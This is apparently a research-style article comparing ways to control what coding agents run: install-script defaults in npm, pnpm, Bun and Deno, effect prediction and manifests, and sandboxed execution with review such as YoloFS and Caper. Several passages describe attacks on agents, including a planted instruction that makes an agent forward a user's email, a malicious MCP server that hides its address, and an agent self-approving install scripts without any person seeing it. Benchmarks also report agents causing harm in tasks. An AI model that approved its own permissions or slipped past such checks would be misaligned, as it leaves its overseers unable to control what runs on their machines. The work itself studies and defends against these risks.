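`npm deny-scripts example-render` writes `"example-render": false` without a version because, according to npm, a denial tied to one version would let every other version run. The `--all` option approves everything still on the list but doesn't override an earlier denial.

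A version-specific approval would stop the `postinstall` script of a hijacked new release, even if the team had trusted the package for years. But like a lock file, it doesn't cover the drawing program that the approved script downloads.

### Defaults in other package managers

npm was late to make this change. stephane-robert.info took the release dates from npm's registry and found that pnpm had turned off dependencies' scripts in version 10, in January 2025, eighteen months before npm 12. The two tools now differ in what happens next. npm finishes the install and prints a warning, while pnpm, according to pnpm's *Build Settings*, ends with an error if nobody has reviewed a script. pnpm also adds the package to its settings file with a placeholder for someone to change to `true` or `false`.

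pnpm is stricter about Git dependencies, too. Approving the name `foo` doesn't approve a package called `foo` from a Git repository, because the name alone doesn't identify the code. The user has to approve either the repository's address, which covers all its later commits, or one exact commit.

According to Bun's *Lifecycle scripts*, Bun by default blocks a package's lifecycle scripts unless the package is on a built-in list of popular packages and comes from npm's registry. If a project lists its own trusted packages, that list replaces the built-in one, and an empty list blocks all scripts. Both lists contain names without versions, so a hijacked release of a listed package could run its script. Deno, another program for running JavaScript, runs no npm lifecycle scripts until someone approves them.

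| Tool | Code from dependencies that runs by default | How to change this |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | None during the install | `allowScripts` in `package.json` |
| pnpm 11 and later | None during the install | `allowBuilds` in `pnpm-workspace.yaml` |
| Bun | Scripts of packages on its built-in list | `trustedDependencies` in `package.json` |
| Deno | None during the install | `allowScripts` in `deno.json` |
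| pip | Build code of any package without a suitable wheel | The option `--only-binary :all:` refuses source distributions |
| Cargo | Build scripts and procedural macros, when Cargo builds the project | A package's publisher can turn off its build script |

pip's option is all or nothing unless the user names packages, and an install fails if a required package has no wheel. Cargo is harder to compare because it runs dependencies' code when it builds a project, and a Rust project is of little use until someone builds it.

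Some ecosystems never needed this remedy. According to stephane-robert.info, Composer, the package manager for PHP, runs only the main project's scripts, and Go's download command runs nothing. Package managers can evidently work without running packages' install code, but these two mostly deliver source code that doesn't need compiling when it arrives, unlike the native code in some npm packages.

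### Waiting before installing a new release

Blocking install scripts doesn't stop malicious code in a package's main files. A waiting period covers both scripts and main files, because the package manager ignores any release younger than a set age. In the earlier example, a thief published `example-charts` 2.4.2 on Monday night. With a one-day wait, Tuesday's install would have chosen 2.4.1 even without a lock file.

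Since version 11, released in April 2026, pnpm has had a default waiting period of one day, as Kochan announced in *pnpm 11.0*. Deno has had the same default since version 2.9. npm added a waiting period in February 2026 but leaves it off unless the user sets a number of days. A change to Bun would give new projects a two-day wait from version 1.4.

A one-day wait is longer than most of the recent malicious releases stayed available. npm removed the bad axios versions in about three hours. *How We're Protecting Our Newsroom from npm Supply Chain Attacks* (Sobol, 2025) gives removal times of about 2.5 hours for a September 2025 attack on the packages `debug` and `chalk`, and about 12 hours for the second Shai-Hulud worm. Socket says the typical attack is discovered within 1 to 24 hours, so a one-day wait leaves little margin for the slowest cases.

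Waiting before installing a new release helps only if someone examines it in the meantime. Security companies scan new packages, so the method doesn't depend on other users installing the release first. But an attacker who expects the delay can write code that looks harmless and does nothing for a week.

Waiting also delays security fixes. When developers of React, a widely used JavaScript library, disclosed a critical flaw in December 2025, users needed the new version at once. pnpm lets a project exempt a particular release from the wait, and `pnpm audit --fix`, its command for repairing known flaws, adds these exemptions automatically. An exempted release may be only minutes old when it is installed, although the block on install scripts still applies to it.

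### How much stops working

Some popular packages need their install scripts. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, names `sharp`, `better-sqlite3` and `bcrypt`, which contain native code, and the testing tools Cypress and Playwright, which download programs. If npm skips a native build, the install still succeeds, but the project fails later when it tries to load the uncompiled module. The `strict-allow-scripts` setting makes a skipped script cause an immediate error, which is easier to diagnose on a build server.

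There is little evidence of how many projects need such scripts. Sobol, an engineer at the Seattle Times, tried pnpm on one of the newspaper's services and found three packages with lifecycle scripts. One made a command-line tool start a few milliseconds faster, another configured a feature that the service didn't use, and the third checked version numbers. The team blocked all three and nothing broke. Setting up script blocking and two other controls took a few hours, and Sobol expects to spend about 15 minutes reviewing each new script.

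WordPress had a similar experience. In the early 2026 ticket *Implement `ignore-scripts` to harden npm usage*, johnbillion expected "short-term pain" from turning off scripts. A later patch, which denies every dependency's install script, passed local install and build checks. Its author kept npm 11 because the project's upgrade to npm 12 was on hold. The patch requires at least npm 11.18 because versions 11.16 and 11.17 wrongly rejected ordinary registry packages when the user blocked remote addresses.

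Two projects that chose to tighten their settings can't represent the whole ecosystem. Kochan's evidence covers more packages, but it is indirect. When Node.js changes version, pnpm can keep about 95% of the packages in its shared store because neither they nor their dependencies are allowed to run build scripts. This suggests that blocking build scripts affects few packages, but one affected package is enough to break a project.

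Publishers can remove the need for many scripts by putting each precompiled version in a separate package and letting npm install the right one, as the build tool esbuild does. pnpm is also testing a way for a trusted machine to run a script once and sign the output, so that other machines can use that output instead of running the script.

### Code that still runs

npm 12 blocks dependencies' scripts, but it still runs those of the user's own project. For an agent that has just cloned a stranger's repository, "own project" means the stranger's code. The attack that Roo Code's default list made possible used a `postinstall` script in the repository's own `package.json`, so the new default wouldn't have stopped it.

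The `allowScripts` list of approvals is part of `package.json`, so a repository's author can approve any dependency's scripts in advance. This is convenient when the author is a colleague, but in a hostile repository the attacker has chosen which scripts can run.

These controls also don't cover code that runs on import or during tests. If the axios attacker had put the malware in the library's main file, npm 12 would have installed it without running anything, and the next `npm test` might have run it.

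pnpm has made the boundary between installing and testing less clear. By default, `pnpm run` checks whether the installed packages are up to date, and installs them first if they aren't. Approving `pnpm run test` can therefore also start an install, though the rules on dependencies' scripts still apply to it.

Packages can influence an agent without running code. Some now include "skills", which are sets of instructions for coding agents. Since version 12.11, pnpm has asked for permission before placing a package's skills where an agent will find them, and it records that decision separately from permission to run build scripts.

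### When the agent gives the second permission

A coding agent can approve scripts itself. npm's approval command accepts a package name or `--all`, and its manual describes no step where a person must confirm the choice. pnpm's command requires an interactive terminal only if it is run without a package name or `--all`.

An agent may approve a skipped install script for ordinary reasons. Suppose it installs `better-sqlite3`, npm skips the native build, and a test fails because the compiled module is missing. The install output lists the skipped package, so approving its script is the obvious fix. If a stored rule in the harness allows every command beginning with `npm`, the agent gives this second permission without any person seeing it.

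In some tools, approving a package runs its scripts immediately. pnpm rebuilds the package, Bun runs the scripts as part of `bun pm trust`, and Deno runs them when the user approves a package by name. The scripts have finished before anyone notices the new entry in the settings file.

A harness can ask a person before running any of these commands. It would also have to watch for changes to the settings files, which agents edit during normal work. Keeping the list where the agent can't write would be more reliable. Similarly, for its shared build results, pnpm accepts signing keys only from the machine's own configuration and rejects any in a project's file, because "a cloned repository is not a trust root". But an agent with the user's full file permissions could edit the machine's configuration too, so a sandbox is needed to enforce this separation.

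Keeping approvals in a project file lets other people review them before they spread. One contributor wrote the WordPress patch with Claude Code and then reviewed the result. Another, in comments labelled as AI reviews, held the patch back for a second opinion on the install policy. Such a review protects colleagues and build servers, but it comes too late for a machine where the agent has already approved and run a script.

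### What the second prompt shows

Turning off dependencies' scripts reduces the damage from mistakenly approving `npm install axios`. The prompts for the good and the malicious release would still be identical, but npm would only have downloaded and unpacked either one, and the script in `plain-crypto-js` would not have run.

Deciding whether to approve a script is harder, because the approver sees a more specific call than before but still has to judge it by its text. Gooding notes that npm's list of pending scripts gives each package's name and the command its script runs, but not which files the script fetches, whether it uses the network or reads environment variables, or whether it writes outside its own folder. If the command is `node install.js`, a script that copies a drawing program and one that steals credentials can look the same.

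Such requests are at least much rarer than installs. The Seattle Times team had only three scripts to consider, so it could investigate each one. It read the packages' documentation and asked an AI model to interpret the scripts, which gave it information that npm's list leaves out. An npm contributor has proposed an automatic report that would provide some of this information. It would flag a script's likely file and network activity and show whether the script had changed since the last approved version.

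## Predicting effects before the code runs

To produce the automatic report that the npm contributor proposed, a program would read an install script, work out what it might do, and tell the approver before anything ran. This third remedy keeps the approval step but gives the approver more information, so its value depends on how good these predictions can be.

### The limit set by Rice's theorem

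In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice's theorem is about the results that programs compute, but one can prove the same limit for their effects with a short argument.

No program can always tell whether a script will ever open a network connection. If one could, it could also tell whether any calculation that doesn't use the network ever finishes, by checking a script that performs the calculation and then opens a connection. That script opens a connection only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every calculation, whether it ever finishes.

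This rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that is right about most install scripts. An analysis can also answer the easier question of whether a script *might* open a connection. A cautious analysis reports a connection whenever it can't rule one out. If it is done correctly, it never misses an effect, but it sometimes reports effects that can't happen.

Suppose the install script of `example-render` downloads its drawing program from a server and builds the server's name as it runs: `host = "files." + site`. What an analysis can predict depends on where `site` comes from.

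| Source of `site` | What a cautious analysis can report |
|---|---|
| A fixed value in the script, `example-charts.test` | One server, `files.example-charts.test` |
| One of two fixed values, chosen by operating system | Two servers, although each machine contacts only one |
| A server's reply to an earlier request | Any server whose name starts with `files.` |

In the last case, the fixed beginning gives no protection, because anyone who owns a domain can create a server name under it that starts with `files.`. If the user's policy allows only `files.example-charts.test`, the analysis must reject this version of the script, even if every reply so far has led to the right server.

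Attackers can also hide an address from readers by assembling it in code. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) shows code from a malicious MCP server for Google Maps. The code starts with Google's real address, then replaces it with one built from two lists of numbers. Someone searching the code for suspicious addresses would find only Google's. An analyser that converted the numbers could recover the hidden address, but not if the numbers came from a server during the run.

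### A forecast from the project's files

The parser that Zhang and colleagues used to extract project metadata for their benchmark can also predict which of the six classes of effect a command will have. It does this by reading the project's files and the shell scripts they refer to.

An early version did poorly on 12 workflows from real projects, finding on average 69% of the effects in each. The researchers used its mistakes to improve the parser, then froze the new version and all its predictions before running the final test. That test had 18 workflows, each from a different repository that the researchers had not used before. For each of the nine mechanisms in their earlier benchmark, they chose one workflow expected to run further code and one low-risk control. One workflow failed during setup, leaving 17.

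| Measure | From the command alone | With project files |
|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 0.770 | 0.926 |
| Average precision | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Workflows with every effect predicted and no extras | 9 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Effects that happened but were missing from the forecast | 10 | 3 |

Recall is the share of the actual effects that the forecast included, and precision is the share of the forecast effects that happened. In the Vite install described earlier, the forecast based on knowledge of the command included process, file and network effects, but the run had only process and file effects. The forecast's recall was therefore 1 and its precision was two thirds. The averages give each workflow equal weight.

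Reading the files raised recall without lowering precision, so the gain didn't come from simply listing more effects every time. All three missed effects were file writes, and none remain if cache files written by Node.js are excluded. But the test covered only 17 workflows, so missing every effect in one of them would lower average recall by about 0.06. It also didn't measure changes to the environment, one of the six classes.

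Zhang and colleagues put each forecast in what they call an effect-bound record. Before the approver decides, the record stores the exact command, the predicted effects, the files each prediction is based on and those files' hashes. It then stores the decision. Evidence from the run can be attached later, but it can't change the record of what the approver knew. If one of the files changes before the run, the command needs a new record and a new decision.

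The forecasts take little time. For the slowest input, 95% of runs took no more than 12.3 milliseconds, or 168.2 milliseconds when Python restarted for each run. Zhang and colleagues also connected the parser to Claude Code's permission system for one `npm run build` command. The connecting program typically took 88 milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice.

The extra prompts are a bigger drawback. The researchers' policy required another decision whenever the files revealed a warning, an added effect or a mechanism that could run more code. This happened in 17 of the 18 workflows, including eight of the nine controls. In nine of the 17 workflows that ran, the policy required another decision even though the run had no class of effect beyond those the command alone had disclosed. A policy that prompts almost every time does little to separate risky commands from routine ones, and it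 adds to the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured.

The parser also needs the files to be on the machine. When a user first asks for `example-charts`, the install scripts of its dependencies are still on the registry. A harness would have to download the packages without running their install scripts, as npm 12 does by default, and then predict the scripts' effects before anyone approves one.

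### What the label "network" leaves out

The label "network" applies both to downloading a package from the npm registry and to sending a stolen key to a stranger. It doesn't show which server the code contacts, whether the code sends or receives data, or what the data contains.

*SkillGuard* (2026), which presents a permission system for agent skills, describes an attack that this kind of label can't stop. The attack planted an instruction for an agent to forward every email in an inbox to an outside address. The email skill already had permission to make web requests and use an outside service, because it needed both to send ordinary mail, so SkillGuard had no basis for blocking the forwarding.

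The paper recommends that permissions also list the domains or addresses a skill may contact. This would block connections to unfamiliar servers but probably not the email forwarding, because the stolen emails would go through the same mail service as legitimate ones. The Nx malware posted stolen credentials to GitHub, which many developers' tools need to reach. To block either attack, a permission would also have to specify the recipient or account and what may be sent.

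### Checking a tool's code against a policy

A prototype from Brown University analyses a tool's own code instead of the files that start it. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* with a tool described only as writing text to a file. They added code that also sends usage statistics over the network, without mentioning this in the description.

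The prototype's analyser follows data from the tool's inputs to library functions with known effects, such as writing a file or opening a connection. It summarises the results in a synopsis. For this tool, the synopsis shows that text the user supplies can affect both a file write and a network message. A program on the user's side compares the synopsis with the user's policy before each call. If the policy forbids network use while the agent is working on private code, the program blocks the call.

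Code analysis alone is too strict about file paths. The tool writes to whatever path the agent gives it, so an analysis of the code alone must count every path as possible. A policy that allows writing only in the project folder would therefore block every call to the tool, including harmless ones.

To avoid this, the tool's developer wraps each file or network operation in a small sandbox. The sandbox receives the user's policy with each call and checks the actual path or server just before the operation. The analyser also checks that the developer has wrapped every such operation and that the tool's code can't alter the policy on its way to the sandbox.

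Adam and colleagues compared four setups in three situations. Each situation had an intended and an unwanted version. In one situation, the agent publishes a project whose settings file either contains a secret key or doesn't.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
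| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

These results show that the method can work, but not how often it would. The researchers designed the situations, used a single tool server and supplied a suitable policy for each request. In practice, a person or a model would have to write those policies.

Users can't analyse a tool's code if it is secret or runs on someone else's server. Adam and colleagues propose that the tool's developer run the analysis and send the user the synopsis. Special hardware on the server would then have to prove that the running program matches the analysed code, a method called remote attestation. They treat attestation as a requirement for a full system but don't list it among the prototype's components.

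The prototype analyses only Rust. Adam and colleagues expect more false rejections in Python and JavaScript, whose looser rules make code harder to analyse reliably. The analysis also can't cover other programs that a tool starts. If a tool runs `npm install`, the analyser can detect that it starts a program but can't predict the effects of the install scripts, so the sandbox has to limit them.

### Latch: predicting an install from an earlier one

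Running an install script somewhere else first is another way to predict what it will do. *Wolf at the Door* (Wyss, Wittman and colleagues, 2022) presents Latch, which does this for npm packages. When a publisher uploads a package, Latch runs its install scripts in a sandbox and records their system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, make connections or start other programs. It turns these into a manifest of what the scripts did.

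When a user later installs the package, Latch compares the manifests of the package and all its dependencies with the user's policy, and can stop the install before any script runs on the user's machine. One test run can serve every user, and the method works for scripts in any language. *NodeShield* (2025), which limits what JavaScript packages can do, covers an install script only if it is written in JavaScript.

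Wyss and colleagues tested two policies. The strict one, meant for developers, forbids install scripts from contacting a server or writing a file. The looser one, meant for the registry's maintainers, comes from a model trained to distinguish malicious packages from harmless ones.

| | Strict policy | Looser policy |
|---|---|---|
| Known malicious packages blocked | 102 of 102 | 101 of 102 |
| Packages with unwelcome behaviour, such as tracking, blocked | 18 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
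| Estimated interruptions | 1 in 63 installs | 1 in 356 installs |

The 101 of 102 result is weak evidence, because the researchers trained the looser policy on the same malicious packages. The strict policy needed no training, but it blocks much ordinary work. Interruptions were rare mainly because few packages have install scripts. Only 36,438 of about 1.5 million packages had one in their latest version, and 16,271 of those (45%) violated the strict policy. The `example-render` script would also violate it, because it downloads a program and saves it.

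A script can behave well in the test and badly later, for example by waiting for a certain date or checking which machine it is on. Latch can therefore also enforce a version of the policy during the real install, using AppArmor, a Linux security module. AppArmor blocked every script that the strict policy's manifest check had blocked. It also blocked 6.2% of the scripts that the check had allowed, in some cases because its network controls are less precise.

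Latch adds little delay. It produced 90% of manifests in under a minute and checked 99% of them against a policy in under a second. But it covers only what happens during installation. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023) cites research in which more than 40% of software supply-chain attacks started when the program itself ran.

### Capslock: watching for new kinds of access

Capslock, which Google (2023) introduced for the Go language, analyses a package's ordinary code as well as its dependencies. It starts from functions in Go's standard library that can do something sensitive, such as reading files, using the network or starting programs. It then traces which functions in the package can call them, directly or through other functions. Capslock's term for these kinds of access is "capabilities", meaning what the code can do rather than a specific power granted to it.

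Google's *Caveats* explains how this leads to over-reporting. If a function reads a file only when one of its inputs is `true`, Capslock reports file access for every caller, including those that always pass `false`. It reports calls it can't follow, such as those into C code or another program, as a separate kind of access. It can still miss effects caused by certain programming errors.

The full list of a package's possible effects can be too long to help. deps.dev's *google.golang.org/grpc*, a Capslock report on a 2023 version of a networking library, lists twelve categories, including files, the network, other programs and arbitrary execution. An approver could hardly tell from that list whether anything was wrong.

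Changes to the list are more useful. McClintock and Dethridge, in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, report that fewer than 2% of Go package updates add a new kind of access, so a team that investigates only those updates would have far less to read. git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) automates this by saving the current list with the project. If an update adds a new kind of access, the tool makes the project's automated checks fail and shows the chain of function calls responsible.

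The tool's documentation advises most projects to ignore file and network access because they produce too many alerts, but these are two of the effects that matter most when someone steals credentials. With those settings, capcheck would not report that a text-formatting package had started to use the network.

Go suits this kind of analysis because its download command runs no package code. Rust is harder to analyze safely because Cargo runs dependencies' build scripts during a build. Harvey's *Measuring Least Privilege* describes an experimental version of Capslock for Rust and calls its static analysis perfectly safe because it executes no code. But the tool first performs a normal Cargo build, so a malicious `build.rs` could do harm before the analysis starts unless the build is sandboxed.

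### Declared effects

An effect manifest lists in advance what a package or tool may do. Latch derives its manifests by observation, but the publisher can also write one, as Android developers do when they declare the permissions an app needs.

A publisher knows what the code is for, but may describe it carelessly or lie. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable settings listed any. Of those 770, 59% understated what the skill's files could do. The 59% figure depends on AI models' judgments of what each skill could do. The models judged that half the skills could run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so in a test run.

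These lists tell the harness which tools it may use without asking, so a longer list means fewer prompts. They don't limit what the skill can do, and nothing checks them against the skill's files. Pandey and colleagues contrast this with Android and browser extensions, whose developers tend to request too much. Those systems enforce the list, so an app that leaves out a permission stops working, but a skill can still use tools it didn't list. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Claude Code applies a skill's list, but Anthropic's toolkit for building agents doesn't read it.

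Bühler and colleagues combine manifests with enforcement for MCP servers. A model reads a server's code and drafts a manifest, which the server's developers can correct. The manifest names general kinds of access, such as reading files or using the network. When the server first runs, the user narrows these to particular folders and addresses, and a container blocks everything else. A container that allowed only Google's address would have stopped the malicious maps server from contacting the hidden address, even if no analyser had predicted the connection.

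The researchers sent 96 of these drafts to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. That saves work, but the rest still needed correction, and the developers who replied may not be typical. The container also doesn't restrict the network until it has downloaded and installed the server's package, so an install script could contact any server before then.

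A package's needs can also change after someone has approved its manifest. If the old manifest stays in force, a legitimate new feature may fail until someone approves more access. If the new version's manifest takes effect automatically, an attacker who publishes a malicious release can declare whatever access the malware needs. A safer rule is to keep the old limits and ask for approval only of additions. This would work well for simple packages. Ferreira, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System*, found that many npm packages only perform simple computations and need neither files nor the network, so a request for either would stand out. But a hijacked release of axios, which exists to make web requests, could send data to a new server without asking for any new kind of access.

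## Running the command in isolation and approving what it did

The fourth remedy is to run the command in a place where none of its changes are final, and then decide whether to keep the result. The approver can see which files `make` changed or deleted, which leaves much less room for error than predicting what it might do with a stranger's Makefile. This is safe only if every effect can be undone or held back until the approver decides.

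### From transactions to undo

*One-way Isolation* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2005) treats an untrusted program's changes much like a database transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. The program can read the computer's real files, but when it changes one, the system makes a private copy and redirects the program's later reads and writes of that file to the copy. The user then inspects the changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The isolation typically slowed programs by less than 10%.

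If someone edits a real file while the isolated program is changing its copy, the user has to run the program again or merge the two versions by hand. Sun and colleagues described this problem, and later systems share it. Their design also does nothing to keep files secret, although it protects them from damage.

Porter, Hofmann and colleagues (2009), in *Operating System Transactions*, built transactions into a version of Linux. The system could roll back a failed software install without losing unrelated changes that other programs had made in the meantime, and installing software this way took about 10% longer. But a program can't send a message to an outside system and wait for the reply within the same transaction. If the operating system holds the message until the commit, the program will wait forever for the reply it needs to finish.

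In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach for language models, arguing that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than the code that produces it. Their system, GoEx, has two ways to undo an action. A language model can write a second operation that reverses the first, which GoEx tests in a container. Or GoEx can keep the earlier version, using Git or a database's own transactions, and restore it. Keeping versions gives a firmer guarantee but takes more storage or time. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so GoEx limits access in advance, for example by letting an agent read emails but not send them.

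### YoloFS: staging changes for later review

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, first released in April 2026, presents YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between an agent and the user's real files. The paper also studies reports of file-system misuse. Of the reports that made clear whether users could recover their data, 40% described a permanent loss, which shows why undo would help.

Suppose an agent runs `cargo build` and a malicious dependency's build script tries to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and to change the user's settings. YoloFS handles this as follows:

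1. The build starts without a prompt.
2. When the script tries to read the key, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that particular file. The user refuses.
3. YoloFS stages every change the script makes, so the real files stay as they were.
4. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent the changed files and the refused access.
5. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try a different dependency.
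6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit them itself.

The user has to be prompted about access to the key during the run because a rollback can't undo the exposure of a secret. The prompt in step 2 is effect-level authorization because it names the file and the operation, and the user's answer can apply to any later command that tries to access that file.

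The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine tool did hidden damage. In one, a tool that was supposed to check code for mistakes deleted source files. The agent noticed the damage and undid it in 8 projects, but accepted the changes in the other 3. In one of those 3, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took the deletion to be a normal part of deployment. YoloFS still had these changes staged, so a user could have rejected them, but no users took part in the test.

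With YoloFS, Claude Code also needed fewer user decisions (0.4 per task instead of 0.9, on 112 routine file tasks), and it completed nearly all the tasks either way. In a test that repeatedly built and patched the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system, apart from 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. Users are unlikely to read a list that long, so a final review works better for tasks that change few files.

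### Caper, step by step

YoloFS leaves it to the agent to notice damage during a session. Caper, the approval system that Wu and colleagues presented in October 2026, instead gives the evidence to a separate model before each command takes effect:

1. The agent proposes a shell command, and Caper takes a snapshot of the container that holds the project.
2. The command runs in that container with the network off and a time limit. A tracing program records its system calls.
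3. Caper holds back the command's output, so the agent sees nothing yet.
4. Caper reduces the trace to a short effects report. The median report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the trace.
5. The approving model reads the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
6. If the answer is "allow", the container stays as the command left it and the agent receives the output. If it is "block", Caper restores the snapshot and the agent receives the reason.

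Caper doesn't run an allowed command again, so the approver judges the same run whose results the agent keeps.

The report covers lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to a server, and text the command printed. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. For each connection attempt or piece of output, it lists the files the same process had read beforehand, since their contents may be exposed. It also lists any credential file the command read, even if nothing else happened, but leaves out the secret itself.

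In one recorded run, the agent proposed running `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a project script whose filename suggests that it checks dependencies. According to the report, the script read `.env`, which often holds passwords and keys, and then tried to contact outside servers. The attempts failed because the network was off. The approver blocked the command because neither action belonged in a dependency check.

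### The same build command in two projects

The earlier example of `make clean && make`, proposed in two projects with different Makefiles, shows what the approver gains.

If `clean` deletes only the `build/` folder, Caper's comparison of the files before and after would show new build products and intact source code. The user asked for this, so the approver should allow it.

If `clean` deletes `src/` and `.git/`, the report would list both deletions, and the approver could see that they go far beyond removing build products. Caper would then restore both folders, and the agent could delete `build/` by itself.

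The approver needs the user's request as well as the report. If the user had asked the agent to erase the whole project, deleting `src/` would have been correct.

This also works for programs that nobody can easily read. In one test, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled tool. The tool also replaced the contents of a source file with a comment. Claude Code's auto mode, which checks the text of the call, allowed it. Caper's report showed the file shrinking from 29 bytes to 11 and included the replaced line, so the approver blocked the tool. The agent then copied the files itself.

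### A benchmark of harmless twins

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark from 13 of the YoloFS projects. In each dangerous task, the user asks for something ordinary, such as a backup, and names a tool to run. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the user never mentioned. The researchers made 102 of these tasks by hiding the behaviour in a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each task has a harmless version with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code does no damage.

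An approver that blocks everything would do well on the dangerous tasks but badly on the twins.

| System | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

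The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent, approving model and other software. Showing the approver the command's effects cut harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. But the approving model came from OpenAI, so the 62.7% doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

With YoloFS, 35.3% of the 102 runs ended in harm. The researchers judged the files as the agent would have handed them to the user, so this figure reflects only the agent's own judgment and leaves out the user's review, which is YoloFS's last safeguard. The agent undid changes in 66 runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing. A careful user might have caught some of the harmful changes.

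Caper's 1.0% is one twin out of 102, counting only blocks of the command that ran the tool. Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks. Only 102 tasks were dangerous, so it must have blocked something in at least five of the twins. Each system ran each task only once, and the 95% confidence interval for Caper's rate of harm is 4% to 15%. Even so, the gap between Caper and the systems that read only text is far too large to be due to chance.

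### Predicted and observed effects

Wu and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare this remedy directly with the previous one. They kept the approving model and the conversation the same but changed the evidence. To make the predictions, a model read the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep, and described the likely effects.

| What the approver saw | Harm | Twins blocked |
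|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Predictions prevented at least as much harm as observation. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks, too few to show that either is better. But the approver still blocked 63 harmless twins when it saw predictions, compared with one when it saw the observed effects. A developer would soon turn off a system that blocked more than half of all harmless tools.

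Unreadable code explains only part of this. When given predictions, the approver blocked every twin that was a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read, but it also blocked 46% of the twins that were single readable scripts. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a prediction leaves the approver unsure, whereas an observed run that changed only the expected files gives it a reason to approve.

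The changed lines matter most when a tool overwrites a file. Without them, the report still shows deletions, but it shows an overwrite only as a change in the file's size. Overwriting caused harm in 10 tasks when the report left out the changed lines, compared with 3 when it included them.

More context didn't always help. When the approver saw the effects report and the command but not the user's request or the conversation, harm fell to 1.0% and it blocked no twins. This is probably because, in the benchmark, damage to a protected file is wrong whatever the user asked for. In real work, whether a deletion is acceptable often depends on the request.

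The approving model must also be capable enough to judge good evidence. With a weaker model, the report cut the share of twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm didn't fall (25.5% without the report, 33.3% with it).

### Results on SABER, cost and delay

The hidden-harm benchmark covers only damage to files. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of harm, including leaked credentials and weakened security settings. Its 716 tasks expose agents to three sources of danger: malicious instructions in the project's files, reasonable requests that the agent could carry out in a risky way, and requests that the project's own files show to be unsafe, such as resetting a database that turns out to hold live data. The best of the 13 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, still caused harm in 54.7% of the runs in which it managed to act.

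Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell and corrected scoring errors, such as treating a search for the name of a file-copying program as running that program. Without approval, their agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, caused harm in 19.7% of tasks. The rate was 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. With the original scoring, the rates were 22.9%, 16.0% and 9.0%, so the corrections don't explain Caper's advantage.

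With YoloFS, harm remained in 21.2% of tasks, which is not clearly different from the rate with no approval. Wu and colleagues point out that undoing a command can't take back a credential it has already sent.

With Caper, the agent caused harm less often on SABER but also safely completed fewer tasks, 48.6% compared with 57.4% without approval. It declined or paused to ask the user in 19.1% of tasks, up from 9.1%. In about a quarter of tasks, it caused no harm but neither finished the work nor had a good reason to stop, compared with about 14% without approval. Caper mostly turned harmful runs into unfinished ones. On the hidden-harm benchmark, by contrast, the agent safely completed many more of the dangerous tasks.

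Each approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, almost the same as for an approver without the report. The sandbox added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. With about ten approvals per task, approvals add a little over half a minute in total. The model calls cost about 1.9 cents per task with Caper, 1.7 cents with an approver that saw no effects, and 0.6 cents with no approver. Most of the expense therefore comes from asking a model about every command, and the evidence adds only about 0.2 cents.

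### Effects that leave the machine

Restoring a snapshot can bring back a deleted file but can't reverse a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, explains that effects like payments often can't be literally undone because they change systems the agent doesn't own. Sometimes a second action can make up for the first, such as a refund for a payment. Of the 435 works the survey classified, only 27 had any way to roll back changes.

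Some systems instead hold back external effects. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's tool calls into a transaction and releases their external effects only when the transaction commits, after which it no longer treats them as recoverable. Like EffectGuard's dry run, this suits tools with a clear final step, such as sending an email. An install script has no such step, because it can open a connection at any point and act on the reply.

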